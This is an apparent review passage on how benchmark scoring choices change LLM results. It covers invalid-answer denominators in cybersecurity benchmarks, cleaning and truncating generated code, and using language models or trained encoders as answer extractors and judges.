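The September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on these rules. It covers 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge to identifying the group behind an attack. The ten models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models, and four models trained for cybersecurity. For each benchmark, Berriche and colleagues reconstructed the original scoring process from the documentation and released code. They stored the outputs and, where possible, changed one setting at a time.

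They write the score of a model *m* as a composition of stages:

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

*D* is the dataset, *P* turns it into prompts, *I* runs the model on them, *E* extracts and marks the answers, and *A* combines the marks into one score. Each stage works on the output of the stage before it, so re-scoring can test changes only to *E* and *A*. Berriche and colleagues checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of fault across these stages and found 34 cases, at least two in each benchmark.

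CTI-Bench and AthenaBench exclude invalid answers from scoring on some tasks, and SECURE appears to do the same, judging by its published scores. In one CTI-Bench task, the model reads a description of a software flaw and names its type from a public catalogue. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The released scorer therefore gives it 100.0%, whereas counting the other 998 answers as wrong gives 0.2%.

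Better extraction would not have helped with those 998 answers, because 945 contained text but no catalogue number and the rest were empty. One reply just repeated "262594". The two valid answers are far too few to estimate the model's accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of only 16% would get both right about one time in 40.

AthenaBench has a task on rating the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. It converts *d*, the average distance between the model's ratings and the reference ratings, into a percentage:

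score = 100 × max(0, 1 − *d*/7.7)

The released scorer drops ratings it cannot read. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same outputs and assigned each invalid answer a distance of 10. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma-4's score fell the most, from 85.4% to zero.

Some of this fall comes from the size of the penalty. Credit reaches zero at a distance of 7.7, so an invalid answer, which is given a distance of 10, also cancels some of the credit from valid answers. If a model's valid answers score 75%, a fall of 55.9 points would mean that about 53% of its answers were invalid. Giving those answers zero credit would have lowered its score by only 40 points. The penalty is also larger than the one for nearly any readable mistake. For example, if the reference rating is 7.5, even the worst possible rating is only 7.5 away.

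### Other scoring results from the audit

Differences between extraction rules were often small but occasionally very large. The largest was on RedSage-Bench, where Primus-Merged's score rose from 0.3% to 80.0% when only the beginning of the reply had to match. The median gap between that rule and matching the whole reply was 1.3 points across the ten models, and four models had no gap. But the benchmark developers' own model, RedSage-Qwen3, scored 10.8% when the whole reply had to match and 86.0% when only the beginning did.

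For severity ratings, the model has to write a code that software uses to calculate the rating. CTI-Bench takes the last code anywhere in the reply, while AthenaBench checks only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTI-Bench outputs. Among replies where at least one rule found a code, the rules gave different results for 30.4%. For Primus-Merged, the figure was 96.5%, because the model often kept writing after giving the code.

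Partial credit also made a large difference. CTI-Bench's scorer for identifying attackers can accept only the right group or also accept related ones. Llama-3.3 scored 44% when only the right group counted (22 of 50 cases) and 70% when related groups also counted (35 of 50). The largest difference was 30 points, for Qwen3.6.

Which scoring method gives the higher score depends on the model. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when its answers were read from its generated text and 86.6% when they were taken from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% from its text and 59.2% from the probabilities.

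A scorer can also treat a technical failure as an answer. SecEval allows the model five tokens per reply, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The scorer searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave the model 0.3% for those that happened to match the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Because the questions never reached the model in the first run, counting the failures as wrong or dropping them would not have given a useful score. The evaluator has to fix the fault and run the test again.

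### What the missing answers might have been

Berriche and colleagues also ran the models through a common harness, software that applies the same settings to every benchmark as far as the tasks allow. The harness counts unreadable answers as wrong, but better prompts and settings result in fewer of them. The results give a rough idea of how the models would have done if more of their answers had been readable.

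| Model and task | Valid answers only | All answers | Common harness, new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, types of flaw (CTI-Bench) | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-4, software weaknesses (SECURE) | 42.9% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Primus-Nemotron, software weaknesses (SECURE) | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.3, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 32.9% | 27.8% | 56.4% |

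The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task for which the first two scores differ by more than five points. Counting invalid answers as wrong gave a lower score than the common harness in all 19, by at least 5.8 points. Dropping invalid answers gave a score within five points of the harness score in ten cases, more than five points above it in three, and more than 20 points below it in six.

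Dropping invalid answers often gives a better estimate of what a model can do with a suitable prompt, but the method is unreliable. It worked well for Llama-3.3, as one would expect if that model's invalid answers had little to do with how hard the questions were. It failed for Foundation-Sec, although about 84% of that model's answers counted as valid. The scorer may have extracted the wrong letter from many of those answers, or the original prompt may have led the model to worse answers.

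CyberMetric shows how a prompt can cause invalid answers. Its prompt ends by asking for the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec returned an empty reply to 490 of the 500 questions, and Gemma-4 copied the placeholder in 404 of its replies. None of the rejected replies contained an answer, so no change to the extractor could have recovered one. In the common harness, which removes the placeholder, Foundation-Sec's score rose from 1.0% to 85.2% and Gemma-4's from 4.0% to 95.2%.

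### Rankings under the common harness

Under the common harness, all ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places.

Berriche and colleagues compared the original and new rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order. The correlation was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions alone does not explain the large moves. They did not repeat the model runs, so they could not measure how much the rankings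 vary from run to run.

These rank changes do not isolate the effect of post-processing, because the harness also changes prompts, token limits and other settings, so the models had to produce new outputs. Berriche and colleagues measured the effect of the new outputs by applying the same regular expression to them and to the old ones. They then measured the effect of extraction by scoring the new outputs with both that regular expression and the harness's own extractor, GPT-5.4.

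| Benchmark | Rank correlation when only the text changes | Rank correlation when only the extraction changes |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |

A lower correlation means the rankings changed more. New text changed the rankings more than extraction did on the first five benchmarks, and less on the last three. On AthenaBench, extraction hardly changed the rankings.

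The harness uses GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, as its extractor and marker. This could have biased the results, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks matched 99.6% of GPT-5.4's on the other nine models, and GPT-5.4 ranked first with either marker. People also checked 120 deliberately difficult cases and found GPT-5.4's marks correct in 113. Berriche and colleagues describe the harness as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct scorer, because some of its rules, including the denominator rule, have defensible alternatives.

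### Re-scoring Korean answers

The number of invalid answers can change a lot without changing a study's conclusions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with each question labeled by the subject and skill it tests. The paper finds that models rank differently in Korean and English. The prompts asked for answers in a box, and the scorer marked any answer it could not extract as wrong. The paper defends this rule by arguing that following instructions in a language is part of a model's ability in that language.

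For the small model Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 97.99% of the Korean replies and 13.33% of the English ones. The differences between Korean and English rankings might have come from the extractor, so the BenchHub team improved the Korean extraction rule and re-scored all the stored replies.

| Model | Failed extractions before | Failed extractions after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
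| Olmo-3-7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

The rankings barely changed. Their correlation with the original rankings was 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 for each group of categories, and most of the remaining difference came from Gemma-3-4B. The study's finding about Korean and English therefore still held. But rank correlation does not measure how much a score changes. With 15 models, one model can gain dozens of points and overtake two others while the correlation stays at 0.99. Gemma-3-4B's original score gave almost no information about how well it handles Korean.

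The team also read 160 of the replies that the improved rule could not handle, and only two contained a valid answer. The others gave no answer, repeated the options or contained irrelevant explanations, so counting them as wrong was reasonable even if the test was meant to measure only knowledge.

However, the published figures for Gemma-3-4B do not fully agree. A separate breakdown in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* still lists 43.40% of the model's Korean replies as having no extracted answer, rather than 1.14%. The paper's main results give the model 6.0% on Korean questions about social intelligence, compared with 69.9% for the larger Gemma-3-12B. Such a low score suggests that the main results still count many unread answers as wrong.

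## Cleaning generated code before it is tested

Many different programs can solve the same task, so programming benchmarks usually run a model's answer on a set of tests rather than compare it with a reference text. The answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests. Running the code makes normalisation and label mapping mostly unnecessary, but one stray word in the answer can stop the whole program from working.

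HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, has 164 handwritten Python problems. Each prompt gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) includes an example problem that asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its four tests include checks that the function returns 5 for 10 and 15, and 12 for 144 and 60.

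The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Evaluators often generate several programs per problem to get a steadier estimate. If *c* of *n* programs pass all the tests, pass@1 for that problem is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. The more general pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

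pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs fail.

### Why a correct program can fail

Suppose a model answers the divisor problem like this:

````text
Here is the function:

```python
def greatest_common_divisor(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
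    return a
```
````

Python reads a whole file before it runs any of it. If the scorer saves this reply unchanged, Python reports a syntax error at "Here is the function:" and runs none of the tests. The scorer has to delete both that sentence and the fences, which are not valid Python either. (Fences are the rows of three backticks that mark the start and end of a code block in Markdown, a simple formatting language.) The four lines between the fences pass every test.

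In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) tested Dream 7B, a model that can fill in the words of its answer in any order. Its raw HumanEval outputs scored around 8% below the result that Dream's developers had reported. The model sometimes put its code inside fences, and when the researchers extracted the function from each output, the gap shrank to under 2%. If these figures are percentage points, the gap fell from about 13 problems to about three.

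The published score gave the researchers a reason to look for a fault. They cleaned only Dream's HumanEval outputs and passed all other outputs unchanged to the standard evaluation scripts. This doesn't bias their main results, because those compare ways of sampling from the same model.

### From the reply to a file that runs

Cleaning usually starts with extracting the code from its Markdown fences. The HumanEval scorer in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) also deletes any part of the prompt that the model repeated. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), which submits extracted programs to the coding site LeetCode, also keeps the raw replies so that others can check the extraction.

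An extractor that relies on fences can extract the wrong text when the fenced text itself contains fences. In *LatentMD* (2026), nine models wrote documents with code blocks. The models misplaced the block boundaries in 22.2% of replies when asked for a tutorial on nested code blocks, and in 55.6% when asked to display raw Markdown. This problem should matter less on HumanEval, where short functions rarely need to contain a fence.

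*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) had models return their code inside JSON, a format for structured data that writes a line break as `\n`. When a model escapes the line breaks twice, decoding leaves a backslash and the letter n in the program instead of a new line. Python reads the result as one long invalid line, and pass rates fall to nearly zero unless the extractor corrects the error. The software also records how it extracted each program, which helps separate formatting failures from reasoning failures.

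The next step is to cut whatever follows the function, such as sample calls or a second function. The body of a Python function is indented, so a simple rule can cut the text at the first unindented line that begins with a certain word or symbol. For HumanEval, *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` and `print`. For MBPP, another set of Python problems, it leaves `def` off the list because the model writes the whole function, including its `def` line. The HumanEval rule can break a correct answer by deleting a helper function that the model put below the main one. The main function then crashes when it calls the helper.

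Indentation may also need repair. When a HumanEval reply continues directly from the prompt, its first line needs four spaces in front. If the software trims spaces from the start of the reply, a first line such as `while b:` moves to the left margin while the lines below it stay indented, and Python rejects the file. Putting the spaces back fixes this error, which came from the trimming rather than the model.

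Some programs also lack an import, a line that loads a library. For example, `return math.gcd(a, b)` solves the divisor problem only if the file contains `import math`. A cleaner can look for the names of common libraries and add the missing imports.

Unsupported characters can also stop a program from running. Sassella and colleagues tested 16 models and found that several wrote otherwise working code with Unicode characters that caused syntax errors. They removed these characters before running the HumanEval tests. Their results table gives only the scores after removal, so it doesn't show how much removal raised them. Removing an invisible character, such as a zero-width space, is safe. But if a model writes `return −1` with a typographic minus sign, removing the sign leaves `return 1`, which runs and gives the wrong answer. Replacing the sign with an ordinary hyphen gives the intended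 `return -1`.

Formatting faults like these affect pass@1 more than pass@8. Suppose a model always solves a problem, but half its replies contain a character that stops the program from running. Its pass@1 is 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%, because only one of the eight programs has to run. EngGPT2, the Italian model at the centre of Sassella and colleagues' study, scored 45.2% on pass@1 and 92.1% on pass@8. They take this gap as a sign of substantial underlying coding ability. Remaining formatting faults could also explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

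The last step checks whether the result parses, meaning that Python can turn the text into a syntax tree of statements and expressions. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) run this check after removing prose and code fences and tidying the format, and they record any file that fails as a syntax failure. The check doesn't change the program or show whether it does the right thing.

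### A cut that breaks a correct program

Cutting is hardest in infilling, where the model gets the code before and after a gap and has to write what goes between, stopping exactly where the existing code resumes. Many benchmarks therefore shorten the output by a fixed rule.

*From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) shows how such a rule can fail. In one example, the benchmark removes the line `for i in str(abs(num)):` from a function that counts the even and odd digits of a number. A model filled the gap with five lines that do the same job. The first four, an `if` and an `else`, turn the number into a string and drop the minus sign if it is negative. The fifth starts a loop over the digits, calling each one `i`.

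The benchmark's rule for one-line gaps keeps only the first line that is neither blank nor a comment, here `if num < 0:`. The code after the gap happens to fit under the `if`, so the shortened program still parses and a syntax check would not catch the error. But the program returns zero even and zero odd digits for every positive number, and crashes on negative ones because `i` is never defined.

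Ahmad and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without post-processing, both as released and after they trained it further on infilling. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Gap | As released: raw | As released: processed | After training: raw | After training: processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 47.1 | 53.3 | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| Several lines | 22.4 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
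| Random stretch of text | 0.9 | 12.4 | 34.2 | 43.0 |

Cutting generated code can lower pass@1, unlike adding a normalisation rule, which can't lower an exact-match score. When the gap to be filled consisted of whole lines, the trained model had largely learned where to stop, so cutting its output mostly lowered pass@1.

For random stretches, the rule instead deletes any text at either end of the insertion that repeats the code next to it. This helped both versions of the model, but it can also delete correct text. If the gap in `print(len(x))` covers `x)` and the model fills it correctly, the insertion ends with a closing bracket and the code after it starts with one. The rule deletes one of the brackets, leaving `print(len(x)`, which doesn't parse.

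### SAFIM's cut by syntax

In *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid such mistakes by using the structure of the code to decide where to cut. Their benchmark, SAFIM, has 17,720 gaps in Python, Java, C++ and C# programs. Each gap covers a block of code, a condition such as `b > 0`, or a call to a library function.

For a missing block, the software starts with everything the model wrote and deletes the last line repeatedly until two conditions hold. The remaining text must form a complete block, and the code around it must have the same structure as in the original program, including its level of indentation. For conditions and function calls, the software works in the other direction, adding one character at a time until the text forms a complete expression and the surrounding code matches the original. (Taken literally,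 this rule would cut `b > 0` down to `b`, which is already a complete expression. No model's score on conditions fell, so the software presumably prevents this.)

The table shows the results for missing blocks. "Failed to compile" means the program had an error that stopped it from running at all.

| Model | pass@1, no cut | pass@1, syntax cut | Failed to compile, no cut | Failed to compile, syntax cut |
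|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 59.7% | 60.8% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| StarCoder | 42.7% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 25.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 31.2% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| InCoder-6B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| CodeLLaMa-13B | 16.4% | 41.4% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
| CodeLLaMa-34B | 1.0% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 14.7% |
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 17.9% |

The top three models kept their ranks. CodeLLaMa-13B rose from sixth to fourth, while InCoder-6B, a model trained for infilling, fell from fifth to last. CodeGen-16B had no way to signal the end of its output, so without truncation it kept generating text and almost none of its programs compiled.

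Gong and colleagues measured cutting by syntax only against no cut, so their results don't show that it beats cutting by simple patterns. They do criticise pattern rules for rejecting correct expressions that span several lines, but they didn't measure the difference. They also chose the prompt that gave each model its best score after the cut. Some models' uncut scores might have been higher with a different prompt, so the table may overstate how much the models depend on the cut.

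### When the cut uses the answer

SAFIM's rule compares the result with the original program, which a code editor doesn't have when a user asks it to fill a gap. In *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction*, Ding et al. (2024) object to this comparison and to benchmarks that cut an output to the same number of lines as the reference. They argue that such rules hide a weakness, since a model that doesn't stop at the right point will leave unwanted code in the user's file.

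They measured SAFIM scores for four models with and without the cut.

| Model | Average with cut | Average without cut |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 52.9% | 47.7% |

The losses are much smaller than CodeLLaMa's, and the order of the models stays the same. The 13.8% drop that Ding and colleagues highlight is a relative figure for one model on one task, where the score fell from 49.2% to 42.4%. They also propose a training method that teaches models to predict how much of the gap is left to fill. Without the cut, this method raised the smallest model's score from 47.7% to 50.0%, less than half the difference that the cut made.

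The score with the cut helps show whether a model can write the missing code, but the score without it is the better guide for someone choosing a completion tool, because any extra code will end up in their file.

### Unwrapping a program or repairing it

Some cleaning steps only do what a user or their tools would do anyway, while others change the program itself.

| Step | Would a user or their tools do it? | Effect on the program |
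|---|---|---|
| Remove fences and surrounding prose | Yes, a chat window displays the code separately for copying | None |
| Put back indentation that the scorer removed | Not needed, because the user still has it | Restores the model's version |
| Cut code after the function | Sometimes | Deletes code the model wrote |
| Cut to match the original program | No, they don't have the original | Deletes code the model wrote |
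| Add a missing import | Some editors suggest it | Adds code the model did not write |
| Remove unsupported characters | Rarely | Changes the model's code |

Ben-Hamu and colleagues' correction to Dream's score belongs in the first row. A chat user would learn almost nothing about the quality of the code from a score that counts programs wrapped in code fences as failures, but that score would matter to someone whose software runs replies directly.

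When the prompt already contains an import, the scorer sometimes loses it by keeping only the function from the reply. Adding it back undoes that loss, as restoring lost indentation does. If neither the prompt nor the model supplied the import, adding it repairs a mistake in the answer. The mistake is easy to fix, but the program would crash without the repair. A pass@1 score that includes such repairs overstates how often the model's code runs as written, and should be labelled as a score for repaired programs.

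## Using a language model to read the answer

A language model can often find the final answer in a reply that matches none of the patterns a rule-based extractor looks for, so many evaluators now use a second model to read the replies of the model they are testing. The second model can work as an extractor, in which case it returns the final answer and a fixed rule compares that answer with the reference. It can also work as a judge, which receives both the reply and the reference and determines whether the reply is correct.

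An extractor given the reply about Janet's ducks might return "$18.00", and the scorer would still need a normalisation rule to match that to 18. A judge would compare the two amounts itself and return "True".

### Inputs, instructions and permitted outputs

*QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan et al., 2026) includes the full prompt for an extractor that reads multiple-choice replies, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) includes the full prompt for a judge.

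| | Extractor | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the question | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the reference answer | No | Yes |
| Main instruction | Report the answer the reply gives, without solving the question | Decide whether the reply's final answer means the same as the reference |
| Permitted outputs | A, B, C, D, "no answer" or "multiple answers" | True or False |

The extractor's prompt also tells it to return the corrected answer if the reply corrects itself, and "multiple answers" if the reply gives different answers without choosing between them. Small models sometimes answer and then invent a new question, so the prompt tells the extractor to ignore answers to any new questions. The extractor must also give a short reason before its output, which helps anyone who checks its work later.

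The judge's prompt has no output for a missing answer, so the judge returns "False" for both blank and wrong replies. The evaluator therefore can't count the invalid answers or try another denominator rule. The extractor's outputs keep this information. One small model that Vitabile and colleagues tested on science subjects from MMLU gave no clear answer to 20.6% of the questions and conflicting answers to another 16.9%. Much of the reason for its 15.2% accuracy was that it didn't settle on an answer, but without these counts the score would look like a sign of very poor knowledge.

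### What a fixed rule missed in 36 models

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 open-weight models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Six tasks were multiple-choice, four required an answer from a given passage, and five consisted of open-ended mathematics problems. The researchers let the models reason first but instructed them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer.

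A regular expression captured whatever followed those words. The scorer then used exact match for multiple choice, Math-Verify for mathematics, and ROUGE-L for passages. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

To find the errors, the researchers had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label every reply using the prompt described above. Eleven people then labelled a random sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's. The researchers attributed a third of the 80 disagreements to replies that could reasonably be judged either way, 19% to reading errors by the people, and 17% to reading errors by Nemotron.

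The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between some models' scores under the fixed rule and their scores based on Nemotron's labels. A parsing error means the rule found no answer, and a matching error means it found one but compared it wrongly.

| Model | Task type | Total | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Open mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
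| Qwen3-32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3 1B | Passage | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Llama-3 70B often left out the "Final answer:" line. On the MATH benchmark, the rule found no answer in 92.1% of its replies, which alone lowered its score by 71.5 points. One likely reason is that mathematical answers are often boxed instead.

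Qwen3-32B nearly always wrote the "Final answer:" line, but the text after it often didn't match the reference exactly. The rule captures everything to the end of the line, so "Final answer: B) 5 m/s" would give "B) 5 m/s", which doesn't match "B". In a mathematics example from the paper, another model ended with "Final answer:" and a boxed 45, and the scorer marked it wrong even though the reference was 45.

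Nearly all the rule's errors on Qwen3-32B's replies were false rejections. On MMLU, the rule disagreed with Nemotron on 28.3% of the replies and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 27.9 points. These figures imply that about 28.1% of the replies were false rejections and 0.2% were false acceptances.

These results partly reflect the weakness of one rule. A few more lines of code could remove a box or keep only the option letter, so the table doesn't show that such replies need a language model. The passage tasks are stronger evidence that one is needed, because a short list of edits can't determine whether a long phrase answers the question as well as the reference does.

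### A small judge trained for the job

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about a million of Nemotron's labels to train a much smaller judge, an encoder with 210 million parameters. It reads the question, reply and reference together and returns a probability that the reply is correct. A probability above 0.5 counts as "True", and changing this threshold made little difference.

The table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron, in percent. The figures are averages over the tasks of each type.

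| Method | Multiple choice | Passage | Open mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Trained encoder, 0.21 billion parameters | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, same training data | 92.6 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no extra training | 55.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B, no extra training | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| JudgeLM-33B, an older judge | 66.5 | 44.2 | 61.3 |

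The encoder did about as well as general models roughly 60 times its size. Without training, a small general model was a worse judge than the fixed rule. So was JudgeLM-33B, even though it was trained specifically to evaluate answers. The larger judges were no more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because Nemotron supplied the labels for both training and testing it. The encoder may have learned Nemotron's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. The human check limits the size of this effect. If Nemotron disagrees with people on 2.5% of replies, the encoder's accuracy against human labels can be at most 2.5 points lower than its accuracy against Nemotron's. The encoder would still beat the fixed rule, which it leads by 7 to 16 points, but its rank relative to Gemma-3 12B and Qwen3-14B is uncertain on most tasks.

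The encoder did worse than the fixed rule for some models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. For Ministral-3 3B, it agreed with Nemotron on 17 of the 30 replies, while the fixed rule agreed on 24. It also did worse for Ministral-3 14B and both OLMo-3 models. All four models often failed to write a "Final answer:" line on these problems, perhaps because their long working reached the 2,048-token limit. Replies without that line are hard for any reader to judge.

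The researchers also tried a combination that needs less computation, running the encoder only on replies where the fixed rule found no answer. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 to 2.6 points over the fixed rule alone. The combination cannot correct matching errors, because the encoder is not run on replies from which the rule has extracted something. It would help Llama-3 70B on mathematics but do almost nothing for Qwen3-32B on multiple choice.

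### Trained extractors

Training a small model to read answers is an older idea. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 19 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to extract answers. Each extractor received the question, the reply, the expected answer type and the permitted answers, but not the reference answer. It could also return "[No valid answer]".

The main test used 4,482 replies from eight models on 11 tasks that were not in the training data. People labelled these replies in two rounds. The table shows how often each method extracted the right answer and how often it gave the right final mark, both in percent. OpenCompass and UltraEval are evaluation programs that used regular expressions, as lm-evaluation-harness did.

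| Method | Right answer extracted | Right mark given |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 39.8 | 70.0 |
| lm-evaluation-harness | 67.8 | 85.9 |
| OpenCompass | 74.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4 | 69.6 (as extractor) | 84.2 (as judge) |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4 | 97.5 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2 | 97.6 |

Marks are right more often than extractions because some extraction errors don't change the mark. If the reference answer is A, the model chose B and the extractor returns C, the reply is still correctly marked wrong. A scorer can therefore look fairly accurate while frequently misreading replies, especially those from weak models.

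The regular expressions were at a disadvantage in this test because the prompts did not ask for a fixed format. The scores for OpenCompass and UltraEval also cover only questions with option letters or mathematical answers. GPT-4's low score as an extractor is odd, because Yu and colleagues had used GPT-4 to draft the labels for their training data. People then corrected the drafts where two GPT-4 prompts disagreed, as well as all the mathematics labels. xFinder's advantage may therefore come partly from having learned the labellers' conventions.

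### How well readers agree with people

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested xFinder independently. They gave 50 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, to five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using four prompts. Four people read the 1,000 replies and assigned each reply an answer option or marked it as having no valid answer. They could not see the reference answers or which model had written each reply.

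The table gives each method's agreement with the people as Cohen's kappa.

| Method | No format requested | Reasoning, then a fixed format | Fixed format only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 regular expressions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Probability of the first letter | 0.75 | not applicable | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
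| Another person | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the prompt allowed only a fixed format or gave worked examples, the regular expressions matched xFinder to within 0.01. xFinder did clearly better on freer replies, but it fell furthest short of human agreement when the models reasoned before answering. The regular expressions did better here than the single pattern in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, partly because the researchers had written them to fit sample replies.

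xFinder's main failure was to return an option where people found no valid answer. The people rejected 58 of the 1,000 replies. Of these, 23 contradicted themselves, 15 had hit the token limit, 12 were irrelevant or chose something that wasn't an option, six were refusals, and two attached the wrong letter to an option. In one contradictory reply, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa".

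To test this weakness on a larger scale, Molfese and colleagues used another language model to create contradictory replies. In some, the reasoning supported one option but the final answer was another. Others contained two complete explanations that supported different options. The larger xFinder returned "[No valid answer]" for only 1.3% of the replies with mismatched reasoning and 3.3% of those with two explanations.

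The 1.3% looks worse than it is, because xFinder defines the final answer as the one stated after the reasoning and was trained to return it, which here means "Africa". An evaluator could reasonably prefer that rule, since "Africa" is the answer the model gave. The failure on replies that argue for two options is harder to defend, because under xFinder's instructions a reply without a clear final choice has no valid answer.

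### When the reader answers the question itself

A more serious error occurs when the reply contains no answer and the extractor supplies one. An extractor that is given the question and the options may be able to solve the question itself, and the model under test then gets credit for the extractor's answer. Molfese and colleagues noticed that xFinder sometimes chose an option for a reply that had hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

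They tested this with artificial replies that listed all the options and stated that one was correct and easy to identify, without naming it. The right output was always "[No valid answer]". The table shows the larger xFinder's results. The last column is the product of the two before it, which gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that sent this reply to every question.

| Test set | xFinder chose an option | Its choice was correct | Accuracy credited to the model |
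|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 58.9% | 68.2% | 40% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.8% | 76.7% | 38% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 67.6% | 82.3% | 56% |

Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the extractor was clearly using its own knowledge. The smaller xFinder also chose an option for 45.7% of these replies on MMLU-Redux, but only 29.3% of those choices were correct. A more capable extractor can therefore inflate scores more when it does not follow its instructions. If 10% of a model's replies contained no answer and the larger xFinder handled them as it did the artificial ones, the model's score would rise by about four points. The artificial replies were meant to provoke the error, though, so ordinary unfinished replies may cause it less often.

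A judge already has the reference answer, so it can wrongly accept a reply just by finding that answer among the reply's intermediate results. Long replies with several intermediate results accounted for 22% of the disagreements between Nemotron and the human labellers.

### Guarding against these errors

The simplest protection is to hide the reference from the model reading the answer, as Vitabile et al. and Yu et al. do. The model then can't pick a number just because it matches the reference. This is possible only with an extractor, because a judge has to see the reference.

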